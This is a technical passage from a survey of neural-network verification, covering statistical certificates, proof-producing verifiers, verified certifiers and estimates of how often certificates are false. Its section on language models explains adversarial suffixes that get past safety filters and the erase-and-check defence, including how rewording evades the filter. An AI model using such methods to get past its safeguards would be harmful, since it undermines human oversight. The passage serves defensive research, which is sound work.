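The limit on failures in practice also depends on how closely the sampling distribution matches the real one. If no part of the region is more than k times as likely in practice as in the sample, the limit in practice is k times the limit from the sample. A sensor whose real values are spread evenly over a tenth of the sampled range gives k = 10, and the limit rises to 70 in a million. If the noise on all 784 pixels is uniform over the central 90% of the sampled range, k is about 10³⁶ and the limit is worthless. Sampling from a wider region than necessary, even as a precaution, therefore weakens the limit.

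### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Plain sampling spends most of its draws on inputs with comfortable margins. Webb and colleagues adapted a technique for rare events, adaptive multi-level splitting, which gradually moves the sample towards failure:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the margins fall below, and keep only those inputs.
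3. Copy the remaining inputs at random until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin back above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimated probability of a violation is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 12 rounds, or 120 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need a trillion draws on average to find one violation.

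Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 of its properties, of which 172 were false. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and, even with ten billion draws, found no counterexample for eight of them. Those eight results would be false as robustness certificates, but they were probably accurate as guarantees for most inputs, because ten billion draws without a violation limit violations to about 7 in ten billion.

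If the property is true, the threshold never reaches zero, so the user must set a probability below which the algorithm stops and reports zero. In one experiment this cutoff was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Splitting can therefore find failures far too rare for plain sampling to find.

However, a reported zero has no proven error bound. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps explore each level perfectly, which they don't in practice. The copies move towards lower margins, so they may all miss failures in a pocket that the surrounding margins don't slope towards, such as the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Splitting is therefore a heuristic verifier when it is used to show that a property is true. Webb and colleagues also accept that their measure may be the wrong one against an effective adversary, who needs only the closest counterexample, however rare counterexamples are.

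A verifier can limit the probability of failure without relying on a representative sample. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes how to divide the input region, guided by the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, to find pieces that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If sound bounds prove the safe pieces safe, the probability of failure is at most one minus their combined probability. For the two-input network with bias −0.01, proving that every input with x₂ above 0.006 is safe limits the probability of failure to 3% under the uniform distribution, close to the true 2.5%.

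### Learning a simple model from the samples

Probably approximately correct (PAC) model learning, the method behind the tool DeepPAC, uses the pattern in the sampled margins rather than only checking the samples for counterexamples. In its simplest form, the tool fits a linear function to the sampled margins and finds the smallest error allowance λ that covers every sample. It then computes the exact minimum of the linear function over the whole box, subtracts λ, and returns "holds" if the result is positive.

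A standard result about such fits says that if the tool fits d quantities and draws at least (2/β)(ln(1/α) + d) inputs, then with confidence 1 − α the true margin stays within λ of the fitted function on all but a fraction β of the inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, the tool fits 785 coefficients and λ, so d = 786. With α = β = 0.001, the formula gives about 1.6 million draws, whereas plain sampling needs about 6,900 for the same α and β.

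The extra samples don't strengthen the formal guarantee, which still allows a fraction β of the region to fail, but the test is harder to pass. On the classifier whose margin is 16 minus the sum of the pixel changes, the fitted function is exact and its minimum is 16 − 78.4 = −62.4, so the tool doesn't return "holds". Plain sampling would have approved this classifier. The benefit on a real network depends on how closely a linear function approximates it, and inputs that weren't sampled may not follow the fitted function.

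### Reachable sets from conformal prediction

NNV, a toolbox from Vanderbilt University, usually computes a set that contains every output the network can produce for the region, and checks whether that set touches any unsafe output. For networks that are too large for this, it can build an approximate set from samples using conformal prediction, a statistical method for predicting the range of future values. n2v, its successor in Python, has a similar mode. According to NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, the tool first trains a simple surrogate to imitate the network. The rest of the procedure works as follows:

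1. The tool computes a set that contains all of the surrogate's outputs over the region.
2. It draws new calibration inputs and measures how far the network's output is from the surrogate's on each one.
3. It sorts these errors, picks one at or near the top, and enlarges the set by that amount.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the calibration inputs, that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. This requires 9,230 calibration inputs for each property.

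That number follows if the tool enlarges the set by the second-largest error. The set then covers too little only if at most one calibration input came from the worst 0.1% of the distribution, and with 9,230 draws the chance of this is just under 0.001. If the tool used the largest error instead, it would need only 6,905 draws, the same number as plain sampling.

For a single property, conformal prediction therefore has no statistical advantage over testing the outputs directly. If all 9,230 calibration inputs satisfied the property, plain sampling would bound the violation rate at 0.075% instead of 0.1%. Conformal prediction is useful because it produces a set, which engineers can check against other properties or pass to a later stage of analysis.

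A set is also useful when a network has many outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. If each pixel had its own certificate, the error probabilities of hundreds of thousands of certificates would add up, so the researchers bound the errors of all the outputs together.

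The surrogate needs no training. The method runs the network on sampled inputs and forms the smallest convex set that contains the outputs. For each new output, the surrogate returns approximately the closest point in this set, and conformal prediction bounds the distance between that point and the output. A preliminary step compresses the outputs, because finding the closest point in millions of dimensions would take too long.

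On street scenes, the analysis of a network with 12.5 million parameters took 18.3 minutes on average, using 8,000 calibration inputs for 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence. On lung X-rays it took 5.6 minutes. The earlier version, which trained a small network as the surrogate, could not handle perturbations with this many dimensions.

All of this assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. Hashemi and colleagues' guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random from the permitted set, although they describe the perturbations as adversarial and define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under every permitted perturbation. In the street scenes, a perturbation of the whole image can change about two million values. As with the 784-pixel classifier, random changes to that many values mostly cancel, so the guarantee offers little protection against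 an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

Tumlin and colleagues say that the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. They tested the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, with three properties chosen at random from a benchmark of 72. The mode returned "holds" for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. They say the test was meant to show that the method is feasible, not to study how well it scales.

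NNV labels these results "unsat", the same label it uses for proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers also choose the method separately for each benchmark in the annual competition. Anyone relying on a "holds" result from NNV or n2v therefore needs to know which mode produced it.

### SobolBox

SobolBox also samples the region, but it gives no statistical guarantee. It chooses test inputs with a Sobol sequence, a formula that spreads points through a space with fewer gaps than random sampling leaves. The 2026 version checks these inputs for violations, then searches for the lowest and highest outputs near the inputs that gave the most extreme results. It uses one optimiser that explores widely and another that follows local slopes, then searches for counterexamples around what they find. If the range of outputs found excludes a violation, it returns "holds".

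This range can be too narrow but never too wide, because it contains only outputs that the tool has reached. SobolBox therefore errs by missing violations. Its developer describes answers based on this range as "high-confidence but unsound" but doesn't quantify the confidence. The formula ln(1/α)/n can't be used to quantify it, because the formula requires independent random draws and Sobol points are not independent.

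For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a random search instead and never returns "holds", because such a search can't prove that a property is true everywhere. The same objection applies to its ordinary mode, because the optimiser can stop at a local minimum.

The search does make SobolBox much better than plain sampling at finding some failures. On the two-input network with a bias of −0.000001, an optimiser that follows the slope reaches x₂ = 0 and finds a counterexample however narrow the strip is. Hidden pockets are a better test of such a tool, but SobolBox was not entered in the SoundnessBench part of the 2026 competition.

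### The CLEVER score

CLEVER scores each input's robustness as a distance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the Lipschitz bound, under which the label can't change within a distance h(x₀)/L of the input x₀, where h(x₀) is the margin at x₀ and L is the largest slope of the margin in that area. For a network with several classes, the method calculates this distance for each rival class and uses the smallest.

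Finding the largest slope exactly is too difficult for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes the slope at many random inputs in batches, takes the largest value from each batch, and fits these values with a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The curve's upper end point is the estimate of L. On the two-input network with bias −0.01, every sampled slope is 2 and the margin at the centre is 0.19, so the score is 0.19/2 = 0.095, the exact distance to the nearest failure.

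If the samples miss the steepest places, L is too low and the score is too high. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case where this always happens. A staircase function, which rounds each pixel up to the nearest of 255 levels, is placed in front of an ordinary network. This barely changes the network's behavior, but the staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

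CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which the theory allows. The ramps can be arbitrarily narrow. If they take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any pixel in 20,000 sampled 784-pixel images lands on a ramp is about 0.002%.

He also argued that the problem can arise by accident. Some activation functions flatten out so much that the computer rounds their slope to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Because CLEVER only estimates a bound, a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

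CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that they intended the score for network designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. When computing slopes, the designer treats the staircase as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives the slopes of the network behind it. The developers tried this on an image classifier with two such transformations, JPEG compression and a reduction of each colour value from 8 bits to 3. The table compares the average scores with the average distance at which an attack succeeded, for three choices of the wrong class.

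| | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Score, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| Score, JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Attack distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The transformations didn't raise the scores, so the workaround works when the designer knows about the staircase. It doesn't help with flat regions that nobody has noticed, and a dishonest supplier wouldn't disclose them. The substituted slopes can also mislead. With 3-bit colour, raising a pixel from 31 to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255 changes the network's input from 0 to 32, a far larger jump than the slopes imply.

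The average scores are all below the average attack distances, as expected if CLEVER underestimates the distance to the nearest failure. But some individual scores could still be too high, and the attack may not have found the nearest failure. Webb and colleagues cite Goodfellow for the claim that CLEVER's estimate is often higher than the distance to a known adversarial example. Goodfellow shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. A CLEVER score is a heuristic estimate and not a certificate, because nobody has proved a limit on its error.

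### Certificates for language models

A certificate for a language model must first define which prompts it covers, because words can't be changed by a small amount the way pixels can. One approach is to define a probability distribution over prompts, such as a fixed question after a randomly chosen introduction. A tester draws prompts from it, runs the model, judges the answers, and calculates an upper limit on the rate of bad ones. With 50 prompts and no bad answers, the limit is 5.8% at 95% confidence. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the limit applies only to the settings used in the test. If the judging misses half of the bad answers, the limit is half as large as it should be.

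Such a limit provides almost no evidence about deliberate attacks. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could add about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token endings to a prompt. Even if a billion billion of them made the model misbehave, random sampling would have no realistic chance of finding one.

Erase-and-check avoids this problem by relying on a safety filter, a separate program that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To guard against added endings of up to 20 tokens, the defence checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the versions is the original prompt, so the defence rejects the attack whenever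 the filter labels the original harmful.

The argument covers every possible ending without sampling, but it is sound only under two assumptions about the filter. The filter must label the original prompt harmful, and it must always give the same answer for the same text. A filter running on a GPU may break the second assumption if the prompt's score is close to the filter's threshold.

Stronger protection quickly requires much more computation. If the attacker may insert up to three tokens anywhere in a prompt, and the resulting prompt is 100 tokens long, the defence has to check 166,751 versions instead of 21. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts at each of the 21 lengths, the defence could reject as many as 21% of them.

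Measuring the share of attacks that the defence stops also requires testing the filter. If the filter recognises 95% of harmful prompts in their original form, the defence rejects those same prompts with any added ending of up to 20 tokens. The 95% is estimated from a sample of prompts and depends on where they came from. An attacker can still reword a request until the filter no longer recognises it.

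## Machine-checkable proofs and formally verified certifiers

An engineer can rely on a "holds" answer without trusting the verifier if the answer comes with a proof that a smaller program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" answer needs a longer argument because it covers every input in the region. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that developers then have to verify only the proof checker. A bug in the verifier may still produce a bad proof, but a correct checker will reject it, so the user won't receive a false certificate.

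Developers can also skip the separate proofs and verify the certifier itself. This is practical only if the certifier is small.

### A proof for a small ReLU network

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example that a reader can check by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, one after the other:

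b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)

b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

The output y equals f₂. The property that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 holds because b₁ is at least 1, so b₂ is at most −2 and y is always 0.

To prove this, the verifier assumes that y does lie between 0.25 and 0.5 and shows that no input satisfies all the constraints. It splits each ReLU into its two cases where necessary, which produces a tree with three leaves:

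- **The first unit is off.** Then b₁ ≤ 0. Multiplying x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, but the left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
- **The first unit is on and the second is off.** Then f₂ = 0, which contradicts the assumption that the output is at least 0.25.
- **Both units are on.** Then f₁ = b₁, f₂ = b₂, and neither is negative. The proof supplies one multiplier for each equation, as follows.

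| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | −2 |
| −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 | 1 |
| f₂ − y = 0 | 0 |
| b₁ − f₁ = 0 | −2 |
| b₂ − f₂ = 0 | 0 |

The checker multiplies and adds. The terms in b₁ and f₁ cancel, which leaves:

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0

The left side is largest when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0, where it is −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It can never reach 0, so this leaf has no solution either.

Farkas' lemma, a standard result in linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints of this kind contradict each other. The checker doesn't need the lemma to confirm a contradiction. If some input satisfied every constraint, each equation would hold for it, and so would any weighted sum of the equations. A sum that is always negative therefore shows that no input satisfies all the constraints, however the verifier found the multipliers.

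The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding changes the first one to −2.001, the sum becomes −2.001x₁ + 2.001x₂ + 0.001b₁ − b₂. Since b₁ is at most 4, the largest possible value is −1.997, which is negative, so the proof is still valid. If the rounding error were large enough to invalidate the proof, a checker with exact arithmetic would find a maximum of 0 or more and reject the leaf.

The checker also has to confirm that the tree is complete. If a proof left out the case where both units are on, the other two leaves would still pass, but a counterexample could exist in the missing case. The checker therefore verifies that every split has both an "on" and an "off" branch. It also compares the constraints at the top of the tree with the original problem. None of this requires division, which helps keep the arithmetic stable.

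### Proof size

Real proofs are much longer because verifiers tighten the bounds on internal values thousands of times during a search. Storing a separate proof for every new bound would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its current upper bound, and update them as the bounds change.

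Some bounds follow from the ReLU rather than from the linear equations. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is also at most 5. The proof records such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule and the multipliers that justify the bound on f. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Verifiers derive many lemmas that the final contradiction never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing them makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88% on average.

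The number of leaves is harder to control. It can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and there may be no general way to avoid this. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false. If every true property of a ReLU network also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Verifying a simpler network in place of the original can produce a smaller tree. Suppose the margin is 3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.1), with x between 0 and 1. ReLU(x) is never larger than ReLU(x + 0.1), so the margin is at least 3 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.1), which needs one hidden unit instead of two. The minimum of this simpler expression is 0.8, so the original margin is also positive.

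A complete proof then has to show both that the simpler network satisfies the property and that its margin never exceeds the original network's. Existing proof-producing verifiers can show the first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) proposes a method for showing the second and describes it as preliminary.

### Proofs from Marabou

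Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on 180 problems about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned "holds" for 113. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the proofs. The rejected leaves were spread over 16 problems, so the other 97 answers had complete proofs. The SMT solver cvc5 confirmed, within 20 seconds for each rejected leaf, that the leaf had no solution, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its multipliers were faulty.

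Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem. The full overhead is probably higher, because the researchers switched off parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still works with only some of the tool's features.

The proofs also do not cover preprocessing. As with MIPVerify, an error at this stage can change the network, and Marabou may then produce a valid proof about the changed network rather than the original.

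The original checker is written in C++ as part of Marabou, so it may have bugs or rounding errors of its own. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). They used Imandra to prove the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on, and to prove that Marabou's multipliers provide the evidence the lemma requires.

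This extra assurance makes checking slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier account of the project, describes faster but less reliable modes, including one that accepts parts of a proof unchecked. A user therefore needs to know which mode the checker ran in.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that the verified checker doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. Their tool, PICID, combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, checks these proofs in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other programs can translate Alethe proofs into the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL for a stricter check.

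More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave an unsound answer to one problem, and the proof for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error. This is good evidence for the method, because an ordinary verifier would have reported the same answer without a proof to inspect.

A PICID proof can contain "holes", which are steps with no proof. Marabou tests each list of multipliers before writing it down, and if the test fails, PICID writes a hole instead. Another solver may be able to fill it. Until one does, the user should treat the result as "unknown".

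### Proofs from faster verifiers

Marabou is slow on larger networks, and the fastest verifiers use methods that are harder to turn into detailed proofs. To address this, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) introduces APTP, a proof format that records the tree of case splits but no multipliers. For the example network, an APTP proof would list three leaves: first unit off; first on and second off; both on.

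Almost any verifier that splits ReLUs can write such a list, and the researchers adapted both alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to do so. Their checker reads the weights from the network file, builds the constraints for each leaf, and uses Gurobi to check whether they have a solution. To save work, it tests a branch as a whole before testing the leaves below it. The checker has about 800 lines of code, while each of the two verifiers has about 20,000.

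The researchers tested 400 true properties of 16 networks, with up to 3,920 hidden units and 1.7 million parameters, and allowed 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, or 91%. Marabou and its checker completed 70, only one of them on a convolutional network. These totals depend on the speed of the verifiers as well as the checkers. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

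NeuralSAT's proof trees had a median of 36 leaves, compared with 180 for alpha-beta-CROWN's, but the checker had to solve harder problems at NeuralSAT's leaves.

The weakness of this approach is that the checker relies on Gurobi's answers being correct. If rounding made Gurobi report a feasible leaf as infeasible, as in the earlier example with p and q, the checker would accept a false certificate. The two verifiers can also use Gurobi, so one fault could affect both the original answer and the check. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests running several solvers to guard against this.

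The table shows how many "holds" answers each system could back with a proof that passed.

| System | Tested on | Proofs that passed | Arithmetic at the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2022 | 113 ACAS Xu answers | 86%, or all of them with help from cvc5 | floating point |
| PICID | several benchmarks | over 99% | exact |
| NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN with APTP | 337 to 400 answers, depending on settings | 93.7% to 99.4% | floating point |

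The shares exclude networks that the tools can't handle, and they aren't directly comparable because a PICID proof contains far more detail than a list of leaves. PICID supports only ReLU networks, and the APTP checker doesn't yet support residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers. None of these systems could have checked whether ACT's 200 "holds" answers on vision transformers were right.

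The annual competition doesn't require proofs yet, according to Ladner and colleagues, and Marabou didn't enter in 2026. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to a particular verifier and so can't be used to test most others. APTP partly addresses this objection, but its proofs would be a weak basis for penalties as long as a rounding error in Gurobi could decide the result.

### Proving a certifier correct

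A Lipschitz certifier is a good candidate for full verification because it only has to compute the constant L and compare L·ε with the margin. The verified certifier that Murray attacked, which Tobler and colleagues presented at the CAV conference in 2025, is a Lipschitz certifier.

Computing L is difficult because it depends on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any input. Nobody can compute this norm exactly in general, so the program has to approximate it, and only an upper bound is safe. Murray contrasts two methods. A layer with spectral norm 3, which multiplies one input by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, can illustrate both.

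Power iteration starts with some input and measures how much the layer stretches it. If both inputs start with equal values, the first estimate is √5, or about 2.24. Later steps raise the estimate toward the layer's true maximum stretch, 3, but never above it. A certifier that used 2.24 would underestimate the maximum stretch and could issue a false certificate.

Gram iteration, the method in the verified certifier, approaches the largest stretching factor from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. Multiplying the weight matrix by its own transpose squares the stretching factors to 9 and 1. The same formula then gives √82, and taking another square root to undo the squaring gives about 3.009. Another round gives 3.00006. Each of these values is an upper bound, so the program can safely stop after any round.

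Tobler and colleagues' proof covers the certifier's calculations but not rounding in the deployed network, so it doesn't rule out the floating-point counterexamples that Murray found.

Murray's repaired certifier has the opposite gap. He used the theorem prover Rocq to check the theory that accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but a separate Python program without a formal proof issues the certificates. A mistake in translating the formulas into Python could therefore cause a false certificate even though every theorem is correct. The Rocq proof also takes some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms, without proof.

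Murray developed both the Rocq proofs and the Python program with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so Murray could concentrate on auditing the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. The Python program has no such check and depends on testing and review.

### Checking the rules behind bound propagation

Proving all of alpha-beta-CROWN correct would be a huge task. A more modest aim is to prove that its rules for computing bounds are sound. ProveSound, a procedure for checking certifier designs, does this for rules written in a small language called ConstraintFlow.

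The upper line for a ReLU is a simple example. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a common rule says:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

An SMT solver can check the rule by searching for values of l, u and z that break it. There are none, so the rule is safe for every such unit in every network. If a developer forgets to subtract l in the numerator and writes uz/(u − l), the solver can return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the faulty rule gives an upper bound of 0.5 although the ReLU's output is 1. The developer then learns about the mistake before anyone runs the verifier on a network.

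Rules for whole layers are harder because the number of units and connections varies between networks. ProveSound therefore works with a symbolic network.

A program can implement a sound rule incorrectly, so proving the rule correct on paper would not have prevented the average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA. A proof about rules in exact arithmetic also doesn't cover the rounding errors that occur when the verifier applies them.

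### What remains in the trusted base

Each method reduces the amount of software that someone has to trust, but a mistake in what remains can still produce a false certificate.

| System | Software and assumptions still in the trusted base | Arithmetic assumed for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | Imandra, Marabou's preprocessing | exact |
| PICID with Carcara | Carcara, Marabou's preprocessing | exact |
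| APTP checker | its 800 lines, Gurobi | exact |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | the tool that checked its proof | exact |
| Murray's certifier | the Python program, Rocq, the axioms | floating point, with standard rounding |

All five also depend on the compiler or interpreter, the operating system and the hardware. A theorem prover usually has a core, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. Developers keep the kernel small so that experts can inspect it, but a bug in it could let a false theorem pass the check.

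Errors can also arise when a program translates the layers and weights in the network file into equations. If the program swaps two inputs or misreads the stride of a pooling layer, the proof will be about a different network. The APTP checker does this translation itself, so it can catch such a mistake in the verifier, though it may make its own. Carcara checks PICID's proofs against constraints that PICID has written, so it can't detect whether those constraints describe the original network. Running random inputs through both the deployed network and the translated constraints and comparing the outputs is a useful test.

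Specification files have caused similar problems. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's earlier specification language, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language a formal grammar and a precise meaning, with definitions checked in the theorem prover Agda. Shared parsers now exist for several programming languages. These changes remove much of the ambiguity, but a parser can still have bugs.

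No checker can detect whether the specification matches what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to let each pixel change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but divides 0.1 by 255 because the original image used whole numbers up to 255. The verifier can correctly prove the property for the resulting region, but that region is 255 times too narrow in every direction, so the certificate will be almost useless for its intended purpose.

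A typing error in the specification file can rule out every input, for example by requiring x₁ to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Every property holds for an empty region, so the verifier returns "holds" with a short, valid proof. Engineers can catch this by checking that at least one input satisfies the input constraints before they add the property.

Mismatches can also arise when the network is one part of a larger system. An engineer may verify the network with one tool and then use the result in a theorem prover to show that, for example, a vehicle stays in its lane. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* describes Vehicle, a framework that carries a single specification of the network into Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda or Imandra, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand. But if the theorem prover accepts the verifier's answer without checking a proof, the verifier becomes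 part of the trusted base of the whole system.

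## Estimating how likely a certificate is to be false

Proof checkers and clean test records make certificates more credible, but neither gives the probability that a particular certificate is false. A benchmark with planted counterexamples measures how often a verifier returns "holds" when the property is false. The user needs to know how often the property is false when the verifier returns "holds". Bayes' rule converts the first rate into the second, but it requires two more inputs, and the result depends heavily on them.

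### From test results to a probability

Take a large set of instances, each consisting of a network, an image and a radius, and suppose attacks have found no counterexample for any of them. The calculation needs three numbers:

- r, the share of these instances that are not robust even though the attacks failed
- f, the rate at which the verifier returns "holds" on the instances that are not robust
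- t, the rate at which it returns "holds" on the robust ones

The probability that a certificate is false is then

r·f / (r·f + (1 − r)·t)

For a worked example, imagine a verifier that returned no false "holds" on the 206 planted cases in SoundnessBench. If its true rate were f, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − f)²⁰⁶, which drops to 5% when f is 1.44%. That is the 95% upper bound on f. The other two inputs are invented: r = 5% and t = 80%. For 100,000 instances, this gives:

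| | Not robust | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| "Holds" answers | 72 | 76,000 |

So 72 of the 76,072 certificates are false, or about 1 in 1,050.

Before the verifier ran, the odds were 19 to 1 that an instance was robust. A "holds" answer multiplies these odds by t/f, which is about 55 here. The certificate is therefore worth much less if the verifier rarely proves true properties, because t is then small:

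| Inputs | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|
| r = 5%, t = 80% | 1 in 1,050 |
| r = 5%, t = 10% | 1 in 130 |
| r = 50%, t = 80% | 1 in 56 |
| r = 50%, t = 10% | 1 in 8 |

The last row resembles the hardest competition problems, where few tools can prove anything and nobody knows how many of the properties are true. A certificate from the same verifier, with the same clean record, would be more than a hundred times as likely to be false in that row as in the first.

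Nobody can measure r directly, since it counts the failures that attacks miss. One could estimate it on small networks with a complete verifier, but only if that verifier is sound.

### Why a single error rate misleads

No verifier achieved the clean record in the example. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, but they were tested on 186 cases instead of 206 because neither supports vision transformers, which raises the upper bound on f to 1.6%. A clean rerun of alpha-beta-CROWN or NeuralSAT would mostly confirm that their average-pooling bug is gone, because test cases are no longer an independent test of a tool once its developers have used them to fix it.

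The 206 cases also aren't a random sample of the problems that users bring to a verifier. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, accept random testing as evidence about a safety system only if each kind of test case is as likely in the test as in real operation. SoundnessBench's networks are small and specially trained, so a tool's error rate on them could be higher or lower than on ordinary networks. The benchmark provides no estimate for max pooling, a common type of layer, because none of its networks contains it.

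Clustering is a more serious problem, because a bug in the code for one kind of layer affects many instances. When it split activations, alpha-beta-CROWN certified every planted case on one average-pooling network and none on another. Zhou and colleagues reran the verifier with five random seeds on a network that triggered the bug, and it certified every planted case each time, so rerunning a faulty verifier gives no new information.

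An average over such results applies to almost no individual user. Suppose 2% of users have a network with a layer that makes the verifier return "holds" for everything, and the verifier never errs for anyone else. The average f is 2%, and the formula predicts that about 1 in 760 certificates is false. In fact, 98% of users have no false certificates. For the other 2%, 1 in 20 certificates is false, the same share as among their instances before verification, because a verifier that always returns "holds" provides no information.

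The 2023 version of Marabou came close to this on vision transformers. It returned "holds" for 19 of the 20 boxes with planted counterexamples and for all 20 boxes without them. The ratio t/f was therefore about 1.05, and a certificate would have lowered a 5% probability of failure only to 4.8%.

SoundnessBench has nine network designs. If each design either triggers a bug or doesn't, the benchmark provides closer to nine independent tests than 206. Passing all nine gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the share of designs that trigger a bug, and about 1 certificate in 55 could then be false. Even this bound assumes that the nine designs are a random sample of those in use. Randomised smoothing partly avoids this problem because its α limits the error rate for every fixed input, provided that the code and the random numbers are correct.

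The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the network to deceive the verifier. A dishonest supplier who knows of a bug can build a network that triggers it, and the verifier's average record on other networks is then irrelevant.

### What agreement between tools is worth

If a second verifier also returns "holds", multiplying the two error rates is valid only if the tools fail independently. Experiments with ordinary software give strong reasons to doubt that they do.

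Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, but several often failed on the same input. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127.

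*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools. Tools and models from several companies generated 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. They tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

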